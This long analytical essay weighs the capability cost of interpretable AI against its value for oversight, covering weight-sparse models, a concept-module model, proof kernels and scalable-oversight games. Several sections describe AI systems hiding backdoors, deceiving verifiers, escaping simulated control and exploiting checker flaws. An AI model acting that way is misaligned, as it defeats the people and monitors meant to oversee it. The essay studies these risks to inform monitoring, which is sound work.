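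Other researchers are looking for those parts directly in dense models. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a dense model's computations can be described as sparsely using its individual neurons as using the features extracted by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained for that purpose. They used the neurons to trace circuits in dense models. If such methods become reliable, researchers will have less reason to pay 100 times as much for a separate model to study. They might still want a smaller research model with well-understood circuits to check whether the methods give the right answers.

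## What measured penalties cost and what they buy

Gao and colleagues report a 100x to 1,000x penalty for weight-sparse models. That is orders of magnitude larger than the "small, fixed scaling offset" that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports for Steerling-8B's concept module. Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B, also claims in *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) that its models become easier to interpret as they grow.

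### Small circuits in weight-sparse models

Gao and colleagues mostly trained eight-layer models on Python code written by OpenAI's GPT-4 models. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training.

The researchers then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to a set with ".add" and to a string with "+=". For each task, they pruned the model as far as they could while keeping its error below a fixed level, then counted the connections left in the remaining circuit. When a sparse and a dense model predicted code equally well overall, the sparse model's circuits were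 about 16 times smaller.

Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute therefore made the circuits about 16 times smaller. That can still be worthwhile. A person can trace the string-closing circuit's nine connections by hand, but a circuit 16 times larger would have about 144.

Gao and colleagues also found that the model did much worse at a task when they disabled only the nodes in that task's circuit. The circuits don't fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other text instead of fixing them at their average. Drori found that pruning can produce circuits the full model doesn't use, which is another reason for caution.

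A sparse model is harder to read when researchers don't know in advance which task to look for. The main parts of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher could plausibly find the nine that matter by inspection. The bracket-counting circuit's main channels have 283 connections, and components that the simplified account omits add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task. Their method is therefore better at explaining known behaviour than at finding unexpected behaviour.

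Larger models gave a better trade-off between capability and interpretability. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it better at predicting code and shrank its circuits. In the wider model, the nonzero weights can go in more possible places, and there are fewer of them per neuron. The added weights are all zeros, but the training code still takes time to process them.

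Training for longer on more text, by contrast, improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger, so a developer can't simply use more data to recover the lost capability.

### Why the zeros still cost compute

A network with one nonzero weight in 1,000 needs only a thousandth as many multiplications as a dense network of the same size. But it doesn't run 1,000 times faster, because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues note that an H100 chip's tensor cores, which are designed for this job, perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. A block of 128 by 256 weights would contain only about 33 nonzero weights, but the tensor cores have to load and multiply all 32,768.

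A developer could use the chip's general-purpose cores, which are slower than its tensor cores, to skip the zeros. Based on raw speeds, this should be faster overall when fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below 1%, which suggests that fetching scattered weights slows the computation by roughly another factor of six. If running time below 1% fell in proportion to the number of nonzero weights, a model with 0.1% of its weights nonzero would run about ten times faster than on tensor cores. As a rough estimate, that could cut the inference penalty to between 10x and 100x.

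Training is harder to speed up. Each step involves three large matrix multiplications of similar size. Two use the sparse weights, but the third, which calculates how each weight should change, multiplies two dense matrices. Even if the sparse multiplications took no time, training would be only three times faster. Only the weights that are kept need updates, but the current method uses the full set of updates to choose which weights to keep.

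The training algorithm also stores running averages for every weight, including the zeros, and discarding most of these averages made the models learn less well. Starting with a dense network requires additional compute. Many neurons also stop activating during training, so the compute used on them is wasted.

Gao and colleagues think researchers can solve the main engineering problems in training, but they call the hardware limit fundamental. A chip for scattered weights must be able to send any weight to any arithmetic unit, and the wiring for this takes up space that a dense design would fill with more arithmetic units. Even a specially designed chip would therefore do less useful work per unit of area than one for dense networks. Existing chips can skip zeros in a regular pattern of two in every group of four, but this at most doubles their speed and leaves 500 times as many nonzero weights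 as the sparsest models have.

Better training methods and software could reduce the penalty for this kind of model considerably from 100x, but the hardware limit would keep it from getting close to 1x.

### What the concept module constrains

Steerling-8B's concept module acts only on the hidden state, the list of numbers that the main body of the network (the backbone) produces for each token. Two small networks read this state. One estimates how strongly each of 33,732 labelled concepts is present. The other does the same for 101,196 concepts that the model found for itself, which Guide Labs calls discovered concepts. Each concept has a direction, a list of numbers the same length as the hidden state, and the module adds up the directions in proportion to their strength. If h is the hidden state, k the total for labelled concepts, u the total for discovered ones and ε the residual that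 no concept captures, then:

h = k + u + ε

Training teaches the module to detect the labelled concepts, to leave as little as possible in ε, and to keep k and u from carrying the same information. Training also randomly removes parts of ε so the model can't depend on it too heavily.

ε is defined as h minus the two totals, so adding all three gives back h exactly. The finished model's final layer therefore receives the same numbers it would have received without the module. Any penalty must come from how concept training changes the backbone or from the compute the module uses, so it is not surprising that the penalty is much smaller than the one from removing 999 of every 1,000 weights.

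A stricter design would leave out ε and force every prediction through the concepts. The developers tried this on a model with about a billion weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that the model lost enough capability that they kept ε.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version without ε. It compares models with and without the module at three sizes, reports nearly identical benchmark scores during training, and calls interpretability a "fixed tax". The later test suggests that this strict version has a larger capability penalty than those scores implied. The penalty measured for Steerling-8B's design is for the more lenient version, which includes ε.

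In Steerling-8B before instruction tuning, concepts account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to each token's score, and ε accounts for the other 12%. But the 88% includes discovered concepts, which have no human-written labels and outnumber the labelled ones three to one, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction is explained in words.

### From a loss gap to a compute multiplier

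To measure the penalty, Steerling-8B's developers compared the best loss that models with and without the module could reach on a given compute budget. They used an IsoFLOP sweep, training four to six models of different sizes at each of four budgets and giving the smaller models more text. Very small and very large models both do worse than those in between, so the losses at each budget form a U-shaped curve whose lowest point is the best loss for that budget. A line through the lowest points at the four budgets gives the scaling law.

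The developers did this for both next-token and diffusion models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the following exponents, with 90% intervals in brackets. A more negative exponent means loss falls faster as compute grows.

| Type of model | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) |

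Suppose an ordinary model's best loss at compute C is a × C^(−α), and an interpretable model's is b × C^(−β). Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives the multiplier:

m = (b/a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

If the slopes are equal, C drops out, so the multiplier is the same at every scale. A next-token loss 10% higher means a 5x compute multiplier, or a lag of about seven months at 15x growth a year. A loss 2% higher means a multiplier of about 1.4x and a lag of about six weeks. With the diffusion models' exponent of 0.053, these multipliers are about 6x and 1.5x.

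The same formula converts a compute multiplier into a loss gap. If weight-sparse models followed the next-token law, a 100x multiplier would raise loss by about 32%, and a 1,000x multiplier by about 51%. A loss gap that looks modest can therefore represent a very large difference in compute.

If the slopes differ, the multiplier changes with scale. The next table shows the multiplier at Steerling-8B's compute budget and at one 5,000 times larger. The calculation starts from an invented multiplier of 2 at 3 × 10^20 FLOP, about the largest budget in the sweep, and uses an assumed exponent of 0.060 for the ordinary model.

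| Interpretable model's exponent | Sweep's largest budget | Steerling-8B's budget | 5,000 times Steerling-8B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 2 | 5.0 | 21 |
| 0.055 | 2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 0.060 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.065 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.070 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A value below 1 means that the interpretable model needs less compute than the ordinary one. The last row uses the exponent the developers measured for next-token models with the module. They say the slopes with the module are probably too steep, because every model in the sweep used the same library of concepts, which is far too big for the smallest models. They don't claim that adding the module would eventually make a model better, although the exponent implies this at face value.

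This distortion can be estimated from the paper's compute formula. In the smallest model, with a backbone of about 10 million weights, the module uses roughly 66% of the training compute. That leaves only a third for the backbone, a penalty of about 3x before concept training has had any effect. In the largest model, with a backbone of 5 billion weights, the module uses about 4%. Because this overhead almost disappears as models grow, their loss falls faster than it would have if the library had grown with them.

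The phrase "small, fixed scaling offset" can also mislead. The paper's scaling analysis uses it for a shift in the exponents, which produces a multiplier that changes with scale; the multiplier is constant only if the exponents are equal. Ismail and colleagues reported roughly parallel lines for their earlier module, which is better evidence of a constant penalty, although its design was different.

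The budgets also cover a fairly narrow range. Within each family they differ by a factor of only 17 or 31, although the paper describes the comparison as spanning three orders of magnitude. Extrapolation magnifies small errors in slope, so over the range in the table, an error of 0.002 in the interpretable model's exponent changes the final multiplier by a factor of 1.6. The evidence is therefore consistent with a small, constant penalty at large scale, but it can't rule out a slowly growing one.

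### Steerling-8B against its forecast and its peers

The developers also used the small models to predict Steerling-8B's loss. A scaling law with a floor for irreducible loss predicted 2.61 nats, and the actual loss was 2.72. A simple power law predicted about 2.25, so straight-line extrapolation can be quite unreliable.

An error of 0.11 nats is about 4% of the predicted loss, which corresponds to about a 1.8x difference in compute with an exponent of 0.072. The part of the loss that more training could remove, which is the part above the fitted floor of 1.94 nats, was about 16% larger than predicted, though the floor is very uncertain. The forecast doesn't directly measure the capability penalty, because it extrapolates from small models that already have the module. Measuring the penalty at this size would require training the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same text without the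 module.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, whose developers used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 11% below the other models' average of 57.8%. It scores higher than Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), but lower than OLMo 2 7B (67.3%) and LLaDA 8B (61.8%), which is also a diffusion model.

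The gap is wider after instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer users' requests. On a somewhat different set of six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averages 33.6% and five tuned peers average 45.4%, a relative gap of 26%. A developer choosing a model for a product would care more about this comparison than the first.

Neither gap is due entirely to interpretability. Steerling-8B used less compute than its peers, and its developers made mistakes unrelated to the concept module. They masked too much of the text late in training, and the model lost about a quarter of its best score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before further training repaired the damage. They also included little mathematics and code in the main training run. Most of the peers' scores come from those models' own reports, whose versions of the tests may have been easier or harder.

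Scale is the biggest gap in the evidence. The largest published estimates for frontier training runs are thousands of times Steerling-8B's 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The sweep's largest budget was about 250 times smaller than Steerling-8B's, so even the largest matched comparisons used roughly a millionth of the compute of those frontier runs.

### Different amounts of explanation

The two results differ mostly because the designs explain different things. The concept module contains about 4% of Steerling-8B's weights. The other 96% can learn any useful computation, provided the result can be expressed in concepts at the end. A weight-sparse model has to do all its computation with very few connections.

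| | Weight-sparse models | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| What training restricts | Almost every weight | The state just before the final layer |
| What a reader can follow | Each step of a small circuit | How much each concept adds to a token's score |
| What remains unclear | Complex behaviour and unexpected tasks | How the backbone arrives at the concepts |
| Where it has been shown | 20 two-way choices in Python | General text, mathematics and code |
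| Reported penalty | 100x to 1,000x | A small offset in small models |

Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose of a drug for a child. Steerling-8B's module might show that a concept about children's medicine raised the score of the number the model gave. A doctor would learn from this that the model had recognised the subject, but not where its arithmetic went wrong. A circuit from a weight-sparse model could in principle show the faulty step, but nobody has built a weight-sparse model that can do the task.

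The module lets an operator suppress a topic or check whether an unexpected one influenced an answer. Steerling-8B can also estimate which words in a prompt affected the output and find similar passages in its training data, though similarity doesn't prove that those passages caused the answer. The developers say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

Their concepts mostly describe what a passage is about. This seriously limits a monitor that has to catch deception, because honest and dishonest answers about a company's finances may involve exactly the same topics. A small penalty for topic labels is therefore weak evidence of how large the penalty would be for a model whose reasoning people can inspect.

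No one yet knows how the capability penalty grows between these two extremes, either. Placing a concept module halfway through the backbone, or several modules at different depths, would make more of the computation interpretable and probably increase the penalty. The strict version without ε is one step in that direction, and its penalty was already large enough for the developers to reject it.

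### Does the model only look interpretable?

A critic could object that training a model on concept labels teaches it to display the right labels without making its computation any clearer. The module guarantees that the contributions add up correctly, but not that a concept's label fully describes what its direction carries. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender. The concept's reported influence would be accurate, but a reader wouldn't know that gender had affected the answer.

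The concept directions line up with suitable words even though the main training run never directly rewarded this, which is the best reply to the critic. A language model rated how well the words each concept promotes match its label, and Steerling-8B scored 3.73 out of 5 after that run, where 3 means the words partly represent the concept and 4 means they mostly do. Concept training has therefore given many labels some real meaning, but a good share are still noisy.

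The score for detecting concepts is less informative because it averages over all 33,732 labels, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. Steerling-8B has an error of 0.002. A detector that ignored the text and always gave the average probability would have an error of about 0.0027 if a typical passage had ten labels and all labels were equally common. Ismail and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how well their module ranked passages containing a concept above those without it. On that measure, detection stayed about the same as their models grew.

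Guide Labs claims that interpretability improves with scale, and its small models show this on all four of its measures. Larger models detect concepts better and separate labelled concepts from discovered ones more cleanly, while more training text makes the directions match their labels more closely. The best way to split a training budget between model size and text therefore depends on the goal. A developer who wanted accurate labels might have to train a smaller model on more text than would minimize loss, and comparisons between the lowest-loss models at each budget leave out that extra penalty.

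Three of the four measures forecast for Steerling-8B came out close to the predictions. Guide Labs reports that the fourth, the overlap between labelled and discovered concepts, was better than predicted, at 1.55 compared with the 2.16 forecast by a law based on total compute (lower is better). But the company also fitted a law that treats model size and training text separately, which it says explains the small models much better. That law predicted 0.62, so the actual overlap was two and a half times the prediction. After instruction tuning, the overlap rose to 2.86, higher than at the end of either earlier stage of training.

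Steering tests more directly whether the concepts affect what the model writes. If a direction represents a concept, pushing the model along it should make the concept appear in the text. When the developers tried this near the end of the main training run, the concept appeared slightly more strongly than when they asked for it in a prompt, but the writing was much worse. About a third of the less common concepts never activated, however hard the developers pushed.

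The developers then trained the model to respond to steering, rewarding it for activating the chosen concept and for using words associated with it. Both the strength of the concept and the quality of the writing improved, and benchmark scores changed little, so the model became easier to control with almost no loss of capability. The improvement is weaker evidence that the concepts had the right meaning to begin with, because the training rewarded much the same behaviour as the test measured.

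A useful control would be to train the module on shuffled labels. If the module then scored almost as well on these measures, they would be weak evidence of whether people can understand the model.

A tougher test is to use an explanation to predict a mistake nobody has seen. Gao and colleagues used the bracket-counting circuit to predict that unmatched opening brackets in a code comment would make their model close a simple list with two brackets, and they did. Steerling-8B would pass a comparable test if someone could use its concepts for one set of questions to correctly predict which new questions it would get wrong.

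## How far a checker can lag behind what it checks

A weak transparent checker is only useful if it can judge work it couldn't have produced itself. How well it can do this depends on the kind of work. A program of a few thousand lines can check a mathematical proof from any system, however capable. But researchers estimate that a monitor far weaker than the AI it guards would stop a simulated escape less than 10% of the time.

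### When checking is easier than producing

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives Sudoku as an example of a task that is much easier to check than to solve. A solver may have to try many combinations, while a checker only has to confirm that each row, column and box contains every digit once. Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* applies the same idea to supervising AI. People would struggle to find every subtle bug in a large program written by a language model, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can more easily tell whether it is real.

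In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Christiano to whether solutions are generally easy to check. His best guess is that Christiano thinks they are, which would let people delegate work to AI systems and reject whatever is bad. Wentworth doubts that checking is generally so easy.

Checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. A programmer can easily write a program that stops, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop (the halting problem). Sudoku belongs to a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check by definition, so it is weak evidence about tasks outside that class.

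A checker can accept the programs that obviously stop and send the rest back for rewriting. This works well if the author can easily write a simpler version. Otherwise the checker's weakness limits what the system can do.

Checking is harder when the author wants to deceive. A company that buys software from an untrustworthy contractor has to look everywhere for security holes, even if the contractor has hidden only one. If there are 1,000 places to hide it and the company has time to examine 100, it has a 10% chance of looking in the right place. Leike suggests that another AI system could search for it. The company can then test any hole that system reports by attacking a copy of the software.

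Many disputes can't be settled by a test. Jurors who hear two lawyers attack each other's evidence can misjudge which lawyer is right, and they can't run an experiment to find out. A weak checker has the same problem if a capable system recommends an economic policy whose effects will take ten years to appear.

### A small program that can check any proof

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's core checker, called the kernel, determines whether a proposed proof establishes a given formal statement. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) reports that the kernel has about 5,000 lines of code, while the tools and library that people use to construct proofs have millions. HOL Light, another proof system, has a kernel of only several hundred lines, according to *A Survey on Theorem Provers in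 Formal Methods* (2019).

A proof assistant's kernel follows a fixed procedure and can't discover a proof of anything interesting. Its capability penalty at finding proofs is enormous, but it can check proofs from systems that no person could keep up with. People can also read the whole kernel. A more capable prover may submit longer proofs, which take more time to check, but the kernel doesn't need to become more capable to check them.

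Even a small checker, such as the kernel of the proof assistant Lean, can contain mistakes. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that a flaw in the kernel could let someone prove a false statement, and from it any other statement. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that nobody reported such a flaw during the release history of Lean 3. Lean 4 is almost entirely new code, and its developers fixed two kernel flaws within a week in July 2026. Release notes from Lean (2026) credit the discovery of the first to a researcher working with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Separate notes from Lean (2026) warn that the second could defeat even the procedure for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

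A system capable enough to find such flaws could exploit them instead of reporting them. One defence is to run several kernels written by different teams. Disagreements between them expose bugs that no single kernel would catch (Lean, 2026). This works very well against accidental mistakes, but less well against a deliberate attack. The release notes for the second flaw describe how one proof could get past two kernels by exploiting a different bug in each.

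### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results, produced largely by an unreleased AI model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, and most of the results took an average of about three hours of computing each. A mathematician who spent a week on each manuscript would need almost 14 years to check them all.

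Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. If each group has one main result, that leaves roughly 216 without a Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

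People soon found mistakes in the collection, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*).

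A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct, because the two may contain different arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the simple theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a false proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. The model used the correct factorisation instead, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but the Lean proof doesn't support the argument the model was asked to translate.

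The same work found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's most prominent mathematical result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can predict infinite speeds. Scientific American reported that the proof's Lean certificate "all but guarantees its correctness". In one step, OpenAI's paper claims to control a quantity using four additional derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean result needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code reach different bounds by different methods.

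These mismatches don't show that the main theorem is false, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean proof may be enough for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but not for someone who wants to learn from the paper how the proof works.

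Somebody also has to check that the formal statement matches what people meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the programmer uses natural numbers, which can't be negative. Suppose a bank wants software that never lets a customer overdraw an account, and a programmer represents the balance as a natural number. Lean will accept a proof that the balance never falls below zero, because that is true of every natural number, even if the software lets customers spend money they don't have.

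Reading a statement is usually much easier than following its proof, so the checker saves people a lot of work. It saves less as the requirement becomes more complicated, because describing exactly what a large program should do can take as much effort as writing it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That result covers the worst cases, so people may still be able to agree on what a particular theorem means, but no program can resolve every such ambiguity.

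### Making answers easier to check

Most work doesn't come with a formal proof, but developers can train a model to explain its answers in a way that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) by training three kinds of model over several rounds. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, while a "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect ones that would fool it.

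The helpful prover became more accurate during training, and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used only the small verifier. But they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Training a prover to convince a checker can therefore make it better at deceiving people as well as at explaining its solutions clearly.

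The method reduces how capable the checker must be, but it may make the prover less accurate. Suppose a model trained only to be correct solves 80 out of 100 problems, and one trained to be easy to check solves 70. Even if the verifier were perfect and used no compute, users would get ten fewer correct answers. That loss counts toward the whole system's capability penalty. Kirchner and colleagues also trained their verifier on solutions they could mark as right or wrong, which is harder to do where people can't judge the answers themselves.

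### Rating overseers like chess players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well language models can oversee models that are trying to beat them. They used four games, each between a Guard, which acts as the overseer, and a Houdini, which tries to thwart it. Models played in both roles and received a separate Elo rating for each, like the ratings of chess players. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

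p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. One rated 200 points lower wins 24% of games, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

Engels and colleagues compared these game ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model had nothing left to learn.

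They first tested this on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4, and the first to reach 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by bringing the total to 1, then 6, 11, 16 and 21. The models' results roughly followed the expected pattern, levelling off once models found the best strategy. After that, a more capable opponent has no advantage, just as it has none against a correct proof checker.

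The four oversight games are more complex. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge reads three rounds of argument between two models and decides which side is right. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a working program and the Guard tries to detect it. In the role-play Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. Another model narrates and decides who won.

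| Game | Effect of greater general capability | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both roles improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

The percentages are extrapolations: the 14 models scored between 1103 and 1377 on Chatbot Arena, a maximum gap of 274 points, and Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines to a gap of 400. Debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance, and it looks much better than the results for the other games mainly because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

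The estimates also assume that developers use nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 1,000 points ahead of the first Guard in general capability, and each of those points is worth one point in the game for both roles. Suppose a Guard also has an 800-point advantage over a Houdini of equal capability. The first Guard would win only 24% of the time if it checked the final system directly. With six equal steps, the whole chain would succeed about 86% of the time.

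Nested oversight could help a transparent monitor, because the monitor would only have to check the next system in the chain, which in this example is 167 points ahead instead of 1,000. But if the later overseers are opaque, people can read only the first one's reasoning. The other five steps depend on each earlier overseer having judged its successor correctly.

### Why some games are harder for the Guard

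Part of the difference comes from what the Houdini has to do to win. In Backdoor Code, its altered program must still pass the original tests, give a wrong answer on a chosen input and avoid detection. Even the strongest Houdinis rarely won much more than 50% of games against the weakest Guards. More capable models won more often because they were better at writing backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the Guard than those written by weaker models.

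This makes the 10% estimate look too pessimistic. A Houdini that already writes a working backdoor every time can't get better at that, so its rating should rise less steeply from then on. Future models might also get better at hiding backdoors, but these experiments didn't show that.

Engels and colleagues also compared the Guards' performance against a single Houdini, a version of GPT-4o. This is close to the choice a developer faces when picking a monitor for one system. One of GPT-4o's backdoors got past most of the Guards, and only three caught it.

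A developer can sometimes make up for a weak Guard by running it more than once. In Backdoor Code, each Guard made five separate judgements and the majority decided. If the judgements are independent, voting improves detection only when a single judgement catches a backdoor more than half the time. A 60% detection rate rises to 68%, while a 40% rate falls to 32%.

The games leave out several things that matter in practice. Backdoor Code doesn't penalise false alarms, so a Guard that flagged every program would always win. The researchers told models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. In Wargames, a model only had to describe an escape. The exact percentages are therefore poor forecasts for deployed systems, but the differences between the games suggest that the largest tolerable gap varies a lot by task.

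### The gap that each task can bear

We can calculate that gap from the straight-line part of this model. Let A be the Guard's rating advantage over a Houdini with the same general capability. Let m be the number of game points a Guard gains for each general point. If the Guard is Δ general points less capable than the Houdini, its remaining advantage is A − m × Δ.

The Guard needs an advantage of about 382 points to win 90% of the time. The largest tolerable gap is therefore:

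Δ = (A − 382) / m

The table shows the result for some invented tasks.

| Guard's advantage at equal capability | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points | None | None | None |
| 400 points | 37 | 18 | 9 |
| 600 points | 437 | 218 | 109 |
| 800 points | 837 | 418 | 209 |

With an advantage of only 200 points, even a monitor as capable as the system it watches wins 76% of the time. An equally capable opaque monitor wouldn't be good enough either, so interpretability isn't the problem in that case. The developer would have to change the task, for example by requiring simpler code or limiting what the system can do.

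The acceptable capability gap also depends on the required success rate. A Guard needs an advantage of about 798 points to win 99% of the time, so almost no gap would be acceptable on a task where it has an 800-point advantage at equal capability.

To convert these gaps into compute multipliers, suppose the frontier's general rating rises by a steady 100 points a year and its effective compute grows 15x a year. For a task with a 600-point advantage, a monitor could be up to about 26 months behind the frontier if m is 1, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 370. If m is 2, it could be only 13 months behind, and the largest acceptable multiplier falls to about 19. A weight-sparse monitor with a 100x compute penalty would be good enough if m is 1 but not if m is 2.

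When m is low, making a transparent monitor less capable does less harm to its performance. In Backdoor Code, the Guards' line is nearly flat while the Houdinis' line is steep, a pattern Engels and colleagues call concerning. But the flat line also means that a weaker Guard does almost as well as a stronger one, so a developer who chooses an interpretable model gives up little performance. In Debate, Guards improve with capability, so the same capability penalty lowers their performance more.

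### A fixed checker and a constant lag

A monitor that works today may stop working as frontier systems improve. The developer can keep using the same monitor or keep training new ones that stay a constant distance behind the frontier. The next table compares these choices over three years, again with invented figures. The frontier gains 100 general points a year. The Guard starts with a 400-point advantage in the game, which gives it a 91% chance of winning.

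| Game points gained per 100 general points | Same monitor after three years | Monitor with a constant lag |
|---|---|---|
| Guard 100, Houdini 0 | 91% | 98% |
| Guard 100, Houdini 50 | 81% | 96% |
| Guard 100, Houdini 100 | 64% | 91% |
| Guard 50, Houdini 100 | 64% | 81% |

Keeping the same monitor is safe only where greater capability doesn't help the system evade it, as in the first row. Debate and Wargames came close to this pattern over the range that Engels and colleagues tested. A proof checker also fits, except where its code or the statement it checks is flawed.

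A monitor with a constant lag can stay equally reliable if it benefits from general progress at least as much as the system it watches. In the last row it benefits less, so it becomes less reliable even though the developer keeps replacing it. The lag would have to shrink over time for the monitor to stay equally reliable.

A constant lag in months means a constant gap in capability only while the frontier improves at a steady pace. If progress doubles from 100 points a year to 200, the gap for a monitor 20 months behind grows from 167 points to 333. The developer would then need a smaller multiplier to keep the monitor as good as it was.

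### Weak opaque models as stand-ins

All the Guards in Engels and colleagues' experiments were ordinary opaque language models. Applying the results to a transparent monitor means assuming that it would catch as many problems as an opaque model with the same general rating. It might catch fewer because, for instance, Steerling-8B's training to detect topics may not help it recognise a lie.

The games also don't measure the main benefit of interpretability. The researchers told every Guard to catch the Houdini and measured how often it succeeded, but they didn't test whether a Guard might secretly help the system it was watching, or fail in use after doing well in tests. A transparent monitor is supposed to make such failures easier to find. In these games, it would be rated lower for being less capable without getting any credit for being more trustworthy.

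A fairer test would use a matched pair of models, one of them interpretable by design, as Guards against the same stronger model. The difference between their success rates would measure the capability penalty in monitoring without relying on general benchmarks. Researchers could then plant the same hidden fault in both Guards, such as a phrase that makes them approve anything, and give inspectors equal time to find it in each.

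Current interpretable models may be too weak for some of these games. Gao and colleagues' Python-only models couldn't follow a debate or role-play. If Steerling-8B falls on the flat part of the curve, where models can't yet play, a comparison would mostly measure its general weakness. A better first test would be a simple one, such as detecting one known kind of fault in short programs.

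## What penalties developers, buyers and regulators have accepted

The parity argument holds that even a small capability penalty is fatal. If so, few people would choose a model that trailed the frontier by several months. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, offer a way to check this because the best of them are usually somewhat behind the best closed models.

### How long a lag buyers will put up with

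Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. Frontier effective compute was growing 15x a year, so a four-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 2.5x in effective compute. The gap averaged 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year. This estimate can differ from the four-month lag because the frontier advances in jumps with each release.

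The lag also varies by task. The table converts findings listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* into multipliers.

| What Epoch AI compared | Published | Lag in months | Equivalent multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | October 2025 | 3 | 2.0 |
| General capability | May 2026 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Judging furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | 7 | 4.9 |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | 3.9 to 4.9 |

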